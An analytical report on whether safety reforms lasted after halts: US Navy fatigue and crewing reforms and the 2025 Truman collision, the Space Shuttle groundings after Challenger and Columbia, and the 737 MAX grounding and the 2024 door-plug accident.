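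The crewing counts cover different ranks and ships, so they cannot be read as a single series. Only the two percentages for the surface fleet are directly comparable, and they show no initial gain that could have faded. The 2025 fill rate looks better than the 2020 rate, but it covers more than the surface fleet and may again be measured against funded positions. According to ClearanceJobs, the Navy's personnel chief at the time had told lawmakers to expect up to 2,000 fewer gaps by September 2025 and another 8,000 fewer in the following fiscal year. Even if the number had fallen by 8,000 from its December level, more than 12,000 jobs would still have been empty.

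The sleep surveys show that sailors were still sleeping far too little, but they include no comparable figure from before the collisions, so they cannot show whether sleep improved. The surface fleet's policy requires ships to give sailors at least 7.5 hours a day to sleep, but the Navy told Congress in 2023 that they had an average of 6.26. That figure comes from a voluntary survey, which only 43% of crew members completed in fiscal 2022, though wearable sleep trackers also showed that sailors were sleeping too little.

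### Which reforms lasted

GAO's 2021 report contained eight recommendations. The Navy agreed with all of them, and Congress made them a legal requirement. By August 2023 the Navy had completed four, and in early 2026 the other four were still open.

The recommendations that the Navy has completed mostly changed guidance and calculations. It ordered regular collection of fatigue data, began comparing crew numbers with required positions, based its crewing targets on risk, and used its actual requirements to project future needs. It has not finished using the data to identify the causes of fatigue, addressing those causes, helping ships that fail to follow the policy, or allowing for the time that sailors will spend on new training, which can itself cut into their rest.

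A lack of funding has also delayed the work. Two pilot programmes used rings and wristwatches to track sleep, and software to plan watch schedules around it. By 2023 the Navy had tried the trackers on 11 ships, but it had no dedicated funding to expand either programme. It now expects to decide by September 2027, ten years after the pause, how to fund and introduce a fatigue system.

Inspections have become more regular. Since January 2023, senior surface officers have sailed with ships in training and asked the ships' leaders about watch schedules and sleep, and ships have assessed themselves every quarter. These checks began more than five years after the collisions, so they are hard to credit to the pause. They may also miss problems they should catch. The Navy told Congress that most deployed ships had met its fatigue goals, but officials could not give GAO documents to confirm this.

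Crew figures have a similar problem. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found that the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling senior positions, which hid gaps in experience. GAO made 11 recommendations for improving the data. The Navy rejected three and had completed one by May 2026.

### The Truman collision

On the night of 12 February 2025, the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship, the Besiktas-M, near Port Said, Egypt. The captain had gone to bed 50 minutes earlier. Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S Truman collision was nearly ‘catastrophic,’ investigation finds* reports that the carrier was travelling at 19 knots when its plan called for five. By the time the captain got back to the bridge, the other ship was 500 yards away, which the Truman would cover in about 47 seconds at that speed. Nobody was hurt, but an impact 100 feet further forward would probably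 have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep.

Navy investigators identified four root causes, Marine Corps Times (2025) reported. The officer in charge of the bridge watch handled the ship poorly, and the navigator failed to guide that officer. The watch teams had little training and experience in handling ships and did not work together properly. The captain, whom the Navy dismissed a week later, had left safe navigation to others. Sailors on watch had worried about the speed but did not tell the officers in charge. The merchant ship's crew also made mistakes, though the investigators could not interview them.

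Fatigue and schedule pressure also played a part. Deck watchstanders said they slept only two to four hours a day. They alternated six hours on watch with six hours off, for a total of 84 hours on watch a week, 50% more than the 56 allowed for in the Navy's staffing model. The investigators also found that senior leaders had treated certain risks as acceptable because of the high pace of operations, much as the reviewers had found in 2017. They compared the collision with the Fitzgerald's because bridge teams in both had made poor decisions and failed to work together.

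The similarity does not prove that the 2017 reforms had worn off, because they may never have fully reached the Truman. The reforms focused on the surface force, while carriers come under the naval air forces. The investigators recommended that the naval air forces write their own policy on crew endurance, and by September 2025 the Navy had extended its rest policy to specifically cover carrier crews, according to GAO's follow-up notes.

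Accident counts provide only limited evidence of the pause's effect. Naval Safety Command recorded five Class A mishaps on surface ships in fiscal 2017 and three in 2018, but it had also recorded three in 2016, so the drop looks like a return to normal. The surface fleet averaged 3.0 a year from 2018 to 2021 and 5.6 a year from 2022 to 2026. If the risk had been constant over those nine years, the chance of at least 28 of the 40 mishaps falling in the last five would have been about 4.5%. This overstates the evidence that the risk rose, because the split between the two periods was chosen after looking at the counts. The counts also include fires and other accidents unrelated to navigation.

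### Whether demand explains the record

If the demand for ships never fell, the pressure that wore down standards before 2017 would have kept weakening the reforms. Some evidence fits this explanation. Department heads on the Truman called the pace of operations "excessive". In 2026 more than 27,000 sailors and two dozen ships supported combat operations against Iran, according to Navy Times (2026). Task & Purpose reported that the Navy's top officer has since told sailors to expect longer deployments until the service has more people and ships. But these examples do not measure demand over the whole period.

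Steady demand cannot explain everything either. Training improved early while the Navy remained busy, and commanders sometimes refused to deploy a ship. The shortage of sailors would have raised the workload even if the ships had no additional work. When crews shrink from 92% to 85% of the required number, each remaining sailor has about 8% more work. The Navy missed its recruiting goals in 2023, which made the shortage worse.

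A comparison of departments within ships supports the same conclusion. Engineering and combat systems departments had more trouble managing fatigue than other departments, and Navy officials told GAO in 2023 that this was because they had a greater shortage of qualified sailors. All the departments on a ship share its deployment schedule, so the schedule alone cannot explain the difference. But the departments also do different work, which could explain some of it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

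Having too many missions and having too few sailors are partly the same problem, because the Navy could lighten the workload by deploying fewer ships or by crewing them fully. In the Navy's fiscal 2022 survey, sailors named workload as the leading cause of poor sleep, followed by uncomfortable mattresses. Officials told GAO the following year that no Navy office was willing to pay for better mattresses across the fleet. The Navy has since started developing new ones and expects to finish by September 2028.

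## The two long groundings of the Space Shuttle

NASA grounded the Space Shuttle for more than two years after losing Challenger in 1986, and again after losing Columbia in 2003. Both times it changed the hardware that had failed and promised to change how it made decisions. Investigators later examined in detail the 14 years of flying between the two groundings, so the shuttle is a rare case where we can see which changes lasted in a single organisation.

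### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

A shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter, an external fuel tank and two solid-fuel rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster to keep hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, concluded that the seals had failed in a joint of the right-hand booster.

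The joint's design was faulty from the start. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's case study focuses on how they came to accept the risk, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) retells the sequence. The design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings. When engineers first found some, they concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and that decision became the precedent for accepting worse erosion on later flights. They also wrongly assumed that the second O-ring in a joint would hold if the first failed.

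In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Engineers later found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but gave the work low priority because the second ring was undamaged and such weather was rare in Florida. They still had no data a year later, when cold weather was forecast for Challenger's launch.

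The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could stop the O-rings from working. Company executives and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center rejected calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre. Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), but its management reversed that advice although its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the written advice or the continuing objections. NASA had also reversed the burden of proof by asking Thiokol to show that a launch would be unsafe.

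The commission put much of the blame on managers at Marshall and Thiokol, who knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and did not tell senior officials. Vaughan put more weight on the organisation, whose many layers kept people from seeing what others knew. She called this "structural secrecy", according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. Replacing a few managers would help much more if the commission's explanation is right than if Vaughan's is. NASA appointed new directors at three of its centres after the accident, but a similar failure happened under different people 17 years later, which favours Vaughan's explanation.

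### What changed during the 32-month halt

NASA needed 32 months to redesign the booster and qualify it for flight. The Rogers Commission had asked NASA not to rule out any design because of schedule or cost, and to run tests that copied real launch conditions as closely as possible and covered the full range of temperatures. These exit criteria were demanding, but engineers could check them by experiment.

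The government also reduced the pressure to fly. The commission had criticised the nation's reliance on the shuttle for creating "relentless pressure" to launch more often. In August 1986 President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching private satellites, and the Air Force and intelligence agencies turned to other rockets. A White House committee later estimated that the recovery cost $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter.

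Changes to the organisation were less complete. NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to its headquarters in Washington, so that problems at one centre would be harder to hide from the rest. The commission had also called for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but withheld that authority. Each centre kept its own safety staff, funded mostly by the projects they were supposed to check. In 1990 congressional auditors concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", but NASA still did not centralise the funding.

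### Cuts during 87 safe flights

Flights resumed on 29 September 1988, and the shuttle completed 87 successful missions before Columbia's last. If the risk had stayed at one loss in 25 flights, the rate up to and including Challenger, the chance of 87 successes in a row would have been about 3%. But a rate calculated just after an accident is likely to be too high. If the risk is instead taken as two losses in 113 flights, the rate up to and including Columbia's last, the chance is 21%. The run is therefore only modest evidence that the first grounding made the shuttle safer.

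In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set a goal of cutting the shuttle's budget by three to five percent a year for five years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this was partly a reaction to a perception that NASA had done too much after Challenger and built up costly layers of inspection. The International Space Station put further pressure on the shuttle's budget from 1994, when the White House budget office began requiring NASA to cover the station's cost overruns from its human space flight budget. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce fell by 42%, from 30,091 to 17,462. The programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade.

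Some of the early savings were probably harmless. The National Academy of Public Administration attributed them mainly to greater efficiency in a 1994 review. But the following year a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended giving its operation to a single company, with considerably less NASA oversight. NASA's safety advisory panel said the word "mature" smacked of complacency.

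NASA took Kraft's advice and in October 1996 signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. The company had to meet safety conditions before earning performance fees, but it also kept 35% of any savings. NASA cut its mandatory inspections by more than half and relied more on reviews and statistics to monitor the contractor's work. The Board found no evidence that combining the contracts by itself added technical risk, although the transfer of responsibilities made communication harder.

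Also in 1996, NASA moved control of the programme back to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran it from headquarters, objected that the post-Challenger arrangement had worked for ten years without a mishap, and he resigned when the agency went ahead. Those ten years of safe flights were consistent with both his view that the existing supervision should stay and the Kraft committee's view that the shuttle had matured enough to need less of it.

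NASA's leaders made these decisions openly, removing safeguards after hearing objections. In 1995, one senior engineer wrote to President Clinton to warn that crews would be in danger if government and contractor teams stopped checking each other. The decisions therefore do not fit Rasmussen's account of drift, in which people approach a boundary they cannot see.

After two close calls on a single flight in July 1999, NASA asked an independent team to assess the programme. The team reported in March 2000 that cost-cutting was weakening risk management and that some technical areas each depended on one person. It urged NASA to restore its safety staff's independence and warned against accepting risk "solely because of prior success".

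NASA acted on part of this warning. It stopped cutting its workforce, promised to hire several hundred people and sought money for safety upgrades. But its five-year upgrade plan shrank from $1.836 billion to $1.220 billion within a year, as rising operating costs used up a fixed budget. The assessors had identified the problem almost three years before Columbia's last launch, but they had no power to make NASA fix it before flying again.

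### How foam strikes became a maintenance matter

Foam insulation covered the external tank to keep its fuel cold. The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris, because parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet foam came off on most flights. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand where the orbiter joined the tank. The ramp lost foam on about 10% of the flights with pictures good enough to check.

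If NASA classified such an event as an "in-flight anomaly", the responsible office had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. The Board's history of debris strikes shows that this requirement weakened.

| Launch | What happened | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| December 1988 | Debris from a booster's nose cap left 707 marks on the orbiter and knocked off a tile | The crew inspected the damage in orbit; NASA adopted a better nose-cap material |
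| January 1990 | Pieces of foam up to 28 inches across came off, including part of the bipod ramp | Engineers made small holes in the foam to release trapped gas |
| January 1992 | The orbiter returned with 159 marks | The next shuttle flew before NASA had closed the problem |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off the bipod ramp area | One office called the tile damage an "accepted flight risk"; another said the foam loss was not a safety issue |
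| November 1997 | The orbiter returned with 308 marks | NASA tested changes over nine flights, then accepted the usual level of shedding |
| October 2002 | Foam from the bipod ramp hit a booster | NASA did not declare an in-flight anomaly and scheduled two more flights before the answer was due |

NASA first called foam loss a "turnaround" issue, meaning damage to be repaired between flights, in 1990. It had not yet announced the first round of budget cuts, so the cuts cannot explain why it began treating foam loss this way. They may explain why it continued to, since engineers had less time and money to investigate.

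After Challenger, NASA started to separate "in-family" problems, which it had seen before, from "out-of-family" ones, so that unfamiliar dangers would get more attention. This rule also worked against safety, because foam strikes were familiar and got less attention.

The repairs failed partly because engineers did not know why the foam came off, and a hardware change that addresses the wrong cause is unlikely to last. The engineers had blamed trapped gas, but experiments after the Columbia accident pointed to other mechanisms.

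The safety office that NASA created after Challenger did not stop the process either. At the review before the November 2002 flight, it presented an estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The estimate left out several known losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. Another presentation included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed, and NASA approved the flight.

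### The February 2004 deadline

By then NASA was also racing to launch Node 2, a module to which the European and Japanese laboratories would connect, on 19 February 2004. The space station was over budget, and the White House would support expanding it further only if its management improved. The launch date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001, but delays had used up the spare time by late 2002. Managers planned holiday work, hired a third shift and reduced some tests. Headquarters sent out a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

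The schedule included four launches in the last five months, a rate of 9.6 a year. The Rogers Commission had criticised NASA for the pressure created by nine flights in 1985, when the agency had four orbiters available, and it would have three for most of the new schedule.

Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure to meet the deadline. Staff disagreed, and the Board believed them because briefing charts showed that managers were measuring progress in days of spare time left. The Board also thought the deadline had influenced the decision to keep flying after October's foam strike, though this was partly an inference about what managers were thinking. NASA had been treating foam strikes lightly for more than a decade before the deadline existed, so the deadline can explain only the final stage of that practice.

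Columbia launched on a research mission on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after lift-off, foam from the left bipod ramp struck its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused because they did not expect a safety problem, so the engineers had to prove the danger without that evidence. Their computer model was designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

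NASA had been more cautious in December 1988, on the second flight after the Challenger grounding. When it learned that debris had struck the orbiter, it had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, so an inspection would have been harder to arrange. Still, the contrast suggests that NASA became less cautious in the 14 years between the flights.

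### Whether the old causes had returned

The Board judged that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It found that a lack of concern about unexpected performance, an ineffective safety programme and schedule pressure, all present before Challenger, "had returned" by the eve of the Columbia accident. But elsewhere it wrote that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. The first finding implies that gains made after Challenger faded, and the second that NASA never made them.

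Some of the gains NASA made after the 1986 Challenger accident were later lost, and one reform was never fully carried out. The pressure to launch eased after the accident but came back with the space station. Headquarters took control of the programme, but NASA reversed that change ten years later. The safety office never had the independence that the Rogers Commission wanted, so its weakness in 2003 was a failure to carry out the reform. Nobody measured NASA's safety culture when flights resumed in 1988, so it is impossible to calculate what share of any improvement lasted.

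The Board's support for Vaughan's theory is also less independent than it looks, because she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Much of the factual evidence still comes from budgets, flight reviews and interviews that do not depend on her theory. The Board also noted that booster engineers had left a trail of increasingly worried documents before Challenger, but investigators found no similar trail about foam. By 2003, then, part of the problem was that fewer people were raising the alarm before launch.

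The redesigned booster did much better. None of the shuttle's 110 launches after Challenger ended in a loss caused by a failed booster joint. Budget cuts and new managers could weaken supervision, but the new joint design stayed in place. But the repair could not protect the crew from other hazards. The Board thought that memories of Challenger had drawn leaders' attention towards the boosters and main engines, which made foam seem less important.

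Organisational reforms can last longer than NASA's did. The Board pointed to SUBSAFE, a programme that the US Navy began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. The Navy restricted each submarine's depth and manoeuvring until the vessel passed an independent recertification. Forty years later, a separate organisation still checked compliance, and programme managers could not relax a requirement without outside approval. SUBSAFE was also relatively well protected from budget pressure. NASA's safety office lacked both this protection and SUBSAFE's independence. The Board chose SUBSAFE because it was successful, so the example does not show how often such arrangements work.

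The Navy also used training to remind people of past accidents. From 1996, its nuclear propulsion programme taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of Challenger. NASA did not use its own past accidents in this way to train new engineers and future managers.

### The grounding after Columbia

Warwick reported that the Board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The Board therefore called for an independent engineering authority that would set technical standards and rule on any exceptions to them. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

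NASA was supposed to carry out 15 of the Board's 29 recommendations before flights resumed, according to the *Executive Summary* (2005) of the Return to Flight Task Group, a panel of outside experts that NASA had convened to judge its progress. In June 2005 one member, the former astronaut James Adamson, said that the damage to Columbia could not happen again because NASA had removed the source of the foam that caused it, according to *Astronomy*.

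Kestenbaum (2005) reported that the group judged NASA to have completed only 12 of the 15 recommendations but raised no concerns serious enough to stop the launch. The group could only advise NASA, which made the final decision at its own flight readiness review. The exit criteria were therefore less strict than they appeared, and no outside body enforced them.

Discovery launched in July 2005, and foam came off its tank again. NASA had removed the bipod ramp, so the foam must have come from elsewhere on the tank, and the repair had eliminated only one source of debris. *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* reports that shuttle officials pledged not to launch again until they had dealt with the problem. The next shuttle flew in July 2006, after the fleet had spent almost three and a half years on the ground apart from Discovery's single mission.

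The task group's members also disagreed about whether NASA had changed. Its co-chairman, the veteran astronaut Richard Covey, thought the agency was handling risk appropriately and needed to fly to learn more. Seven of the 26 members published a much harsher assessment. Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005) reports that they accused NASA of setting unrealistic deadlines and cutting technical corners to meet them. They thought the agency had not learned the lessons it should have.

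Daniel Crippen and colleagues (2005) also warned in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that judging the recommendations one at a time could make the overall effort look better than it was. Vaughan had found a similar weakness in NASA's flight reviews, where each foam strike or damaged seal looked acceptable on its own. The seven were a minority, and they were judging the preparations before years of normal flying had tested them. But their complaint shows that schedule pressure can affect a halt before it ends.

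### Did the second grounding work better?

The shuttle flew 22 times between July 2005 and its retirement in July 2011 without losing another crew. One explanation is that NASA learned more from Columbia than from Challenger. Its response to foam loss did change. NASA launched another shuttle the month after the foam strike of October 2002, but waited a year to launch again after the foam loss of July 2005.

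That comparison is weak evidence of whether the change lasted, because it concerns the first flight after a long grounding. NASA had also been careful in December 1988, but soon afterwards it came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter.

The other explanation is that the programme ended before its safeguards had time to weaken. By September 1994, six years after the first return to flight, NASA had not lost another crew either. It had not yet handed the shuttle's operation to one contractor, moved control back to Houston or made the second round of job cuts.

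The 22 safe flights after the second grounding are too few to show which of these explanations is correct. Even if the grounding had achieved nothing and the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights had continued, the chance of completing all 22 safely would have been about two in three. That chance would have fallen below 5% only after about 168 consecutive safe flights, and the shuttle made only 135 flights in total.

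NASA's records of how it handled problems between 2006 and 2011 would be more informative. After the first grounding, flight reviews showed growing tolerance of foam strikes within four years, more than a decade before the next fatal accident.

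## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding and the 2024 door-plug accident

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two fatal crashes, until Boeing had fixed the design fault behind them. A little over three years after the grounding ended, a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. This time the FAA grounded some of the aircraft for a few weeks and limited how many Boeing could build each month. The two responses allow a comparison between a halt and a slowdown at one company, although the faults were very different.

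### The fault behind the crashes

A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Boeing had given the aircraft a system called MCAS to prevent a stall, in which a wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. Flying reported that the system relied on a single sensor, which gave a faulty reading. Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* reported that in both crashes MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to regain control.

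The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. The order did not stop production. Airlines had nearly 400 of the jets in service, and Boeing built and stored about 450 more before the grounding ended, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 737 Max cleared by FAA to take to the skies again*.

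On 18 November 2020 the FAA (2020) told foreign regulators what it required of US airlines, including new software for the flight-control computers and cockpit displays. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, so a single bad reading can no longer trigger it. Airlines also had to separate some of the wiring and put pilots through simulator training, which the FAA had not required when the MAX entered service. AIN (2020) reported that the agency would approve each US airline's revised training programme and certify each new aircraft itself before delivery. The FAA also lifted the grounding order on 18 November (*737 MAX Timeline*, 2022), but each parked jet had to stay grounded until its airline had done the work.

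These exit criteria were strict, and Boeing could not decide for itself whether it had met them. The MCAS fault does not appear to have caused another crash. The FAA certified two more versions of the aircraft in 2026, which it is unlikely to have done if MCAS had failed again. For the smaller one, the MAX-7, the FAA (2026) directly reviewed work on the flight controls and required design changes. Boeing (2026) says the larger one, the 737-10, has an improved system for measuring the wing's angle. Like the shuttle's redesigned booster joint, the MCAS repair does not depend on people staying vigilant when the schedule is tight.

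### What the grounding did not cover

When the grounding ended, Boeing said that the crashes and their lessons had "reshaped our company". But the FAA's conditions dealt with the aircraft's design and its pilots, and included little about how Boeing's workers assembled it.

A 2015 settlement with the FAA over alleged quality and certification lapses required Boeing to create a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. Boeing's voluntary version began operating in June 2021 but had not fully reached the 737 production line by January 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, later interviewed 15 people who worked on the line, and none could explain what a safety management system was.

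The grounding may also have made the factory less safe. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that Boeing cut production after the crashes and stopped hiring, even to replace people who left. The pandemic then drove out more staff, especially those old enough to retire. When Boeing tried to raise production in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to 25 or 30% in a decade. Boeing's senior vice president of quality did not know of any assessment of the risk this created.

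The pandemic makes it impossible to tell how much of this loss the grounding caused. But the hiring freeze began before the pandemic, and it shows that a halt can create a new hazard while removing an existing one.

### The missing bolts

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the 737 have an emergency exit. Four bolts stop it from sliding upwards out of its fittings. On 1 September 2023, Boeing asked its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, to repair five damaged rivets beside the left plug of a MAX 9. Five days later a contractor for Spirit recorded that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one.

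By 17 September the managers had concluded that workers would have to open the plug to reach the rivets. According to an entry in Boeing's tracking system, someone first had to write a removal record, which lists the steps for putting a part back and the inspections that come afterward. Somebody opened the plug the next morning without one. The employee who usually did this job was on leave. He thought he was the only person proficient with every type of 737 door. Four colleagues whom the NTSB interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had opened a plug.

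Somebody closed the door plug on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph sent at about 18:39 shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day an inspector signed off the repair after checking the paperwork but not the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug. Investigators never found out who had opened or closed it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that, according to investigators, even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident.

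The door plug gradually moved upwards over the next 154 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. On 5 January 2024 it broke away about six minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. The company had revised it 11 times in ten years. A former head of quality said that when people failed to follow the instruction, Boeing had tried to clarify it or add information, which made it more and more complex.

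Boeing had also sent staff 12 alerts about the instruction between 2020 and 2023. One of them, on 24 July 2023, reminded all employees to document the removal of parts. Eight weeks later, workers opened the plug without recording it. Many stand-downs offer much the same kind of reminder, and this one did not prevent the mistake it warned about. It may still have prevented others, since nobody knows how often workers would have skipped the record without it.

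Production pressure is a less obvious explanation. Several workers mentioned pressure, but most did not consider it undue, and none said that anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. Still, the aircraft kept moving down the line while the rivets still needed repair, so other teams were fitting out the cabin before that work was finished.

The FAA's check of each aircraft did not catch the mistake either. The agency had been issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates itself since 2019, so it must have certified this aircraft, but certification is the last stage of production, and by then the wall panels hid the plug. The FAA's earlier audits had also missed the wider problem. In the year to September 2023, it carried out 76 audits at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and recorded 68 alleged breaches, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. Some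 inspectors knew that the instruction had a history of problems, but the FAA destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case and had no good way to spot repeated faults. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said in the agency's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing and the FAA should both have seen the deficiencies beforehand.

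### Inspections, audits and stand-downs

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s until their operators had inspected the plugs. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) put the work at four to eight hours per jet. By the end of January, operators had inspected all but four, and every inspected jet had its bolts in place. The inspections therefore showed that the mistake was not widespread among aircraft already flying, but they could not show whether the factory would repeat it.

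In a separate six-week audit of Boeing and Spirit, the FAA found multiple alleged breaches in how they controlled manufacturing, handled and stored parts, and checked products. The agency did not publish the number of alleged breaches, citing a continuing investigation. In February 2024 it also told Boeing to act on the findings of an expert panel's review of the company's safety culture, which Congress had required in a 2020 law passed after the MAX crashes. Boeing had 90 days to produce a plan that addressed both the audit and the panel's findings. In June 2025 the NTSB recommended another independent review of the safety culture because Boeing needed accurate and continuing data on it.

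Boeing's own response included one-day quality stand-downs at every major commercial aircraft facility, where more than 70,000 employees gave their views on how to improve safety and quality. Asking workers what is wrong is more useful than lecturing them, since they may know about hazards that managers have missed. But Boeing introduced so many other measures around the same time that no one can isolate the effect of the stand-downs.

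Some of those other measures changed how the work is done. In June 2024, Boeing revised the removal instruction and restricted its computer system so that only people with extra training can start a removal record. New members of the door team must now perform each listed task ten times under supervision. On the 737 line, an aircraft may not move to the next position until workers finish certain jobs, unless managers have assessed the risk and planned how to deal with it. These rules should outlast the effects of a day of discussion, though managers who want to keep the line moving could start granting exceptions too readily.

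The most durable measure is probably a new plug design. It adds two devices that hold the plug in place even if all four bolts are missing, and workers cannot fit the wall panel until both are engaged. Cords keep removed bolts hanging in view. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start using the design in new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

### A cap that rises on evidence

On 24 January 2024 the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it could not expand MAX production. The cap was 38 aircraft a month, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Boeing had been building about 30 to 38 a month before the accident, so the cap limited growth more than it cut output.

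Boeing needed the FAA's approval to build faster. The company chose six measures of how well the factory was working and worked with the agency to focus them more on risk. They include the share of employees who are proficient, the hours spent correcting faults on each aircraft, shortages of parts from suppliers, and the number of jobs unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. Each measure has a level that triggers corrective action, but the NTSB's account does not give those levels, so outsiders cannot check how demanding they are. The FAA (2024) said that its senior leaders would discuss the figures with Boeing weekly and that it would review progress monthly.

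The table combines production figures from the NTSB and Value the Markets with later figures from Corry's *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (2026) and CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

| Period | 737s a month | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | About 52 | Before the MAX crashes |
| Height of the pandemic slowdown | Fewer than 10 | Grounding and pandemic |
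| Shortly before the 2024 accident | About 30 to 38 | Boeing was hiring and raising output |
| 2024 | Well below 38 | Investigations, and a strike of almost eight weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 38 | Boeing reached the cap |
| June 2026 | 42 to 47 | The FAA had approved 47 in May |
| October 2026 | Not yet stable at 47 | Boeing planned 52 for the second half of 2027 |

For much of this time, Boeing's own difficulties limited output more than the cap did, and in 2024 the company could not reach the permitted 38 a month. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, reported that the FAA approved a rate of 47 a month in May 2026, but five months later Boeing had still not stabilised production at that level. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributed the delay to slow wing production. Boeing also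 said it would miss its 737 delivery target of 500 for the year.

The best sign of a lasting improvement is the amount of rework, meaning work that staff have to correct. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025. Production rose over the same period, so the gain continued despite a heavier workload, at least for 21 months. But Ortberg did not give the underlying figures, and rework includes only faults that someone has noticed, so it would not have included four missing bolts behind a wall panel. Less rework should still reduce the risk of such a mistake, because workers have fewer reasons to remove finished parts.

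The FAA also tested whether it could return some of its checks to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. After eight months, the agency had seen comparable quality findings whichever of them issued the certificates, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing. Alternating weeks is a fairer test than a year-to-year comparison because both were checking output from the same factories over the same months. However, Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may have been unusually careful. The test also could not reveal faults that both missed, such as bolts hidden behind a panel.

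The FAA has kept some control over further growth. In November 2026 it added the 737 to Boeing's production certificate for its factory in Everett, Washington, where the company has a new assembly line. But Boeing still had to pass an audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026). Boeing is under strong pressure to grow, with 4,870 unfilled orders in June 2026. Its long-term target was 63 jets a month, and it was studying rates as high as 70.

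### Halting compared with slowing down

Grounding the fleet made sense for MCAS because every MAX had the same fault and each flight exposed passengers to it. Engineers could also fix the software and test it while the planes were on the ground. Factory practices are harder to test during a halt, because nobody can see whether workers follow a new procedure until they are building aircraft again. A production cap lets inspectors watch workers use the procedure at a moderate pace before production speeds up.

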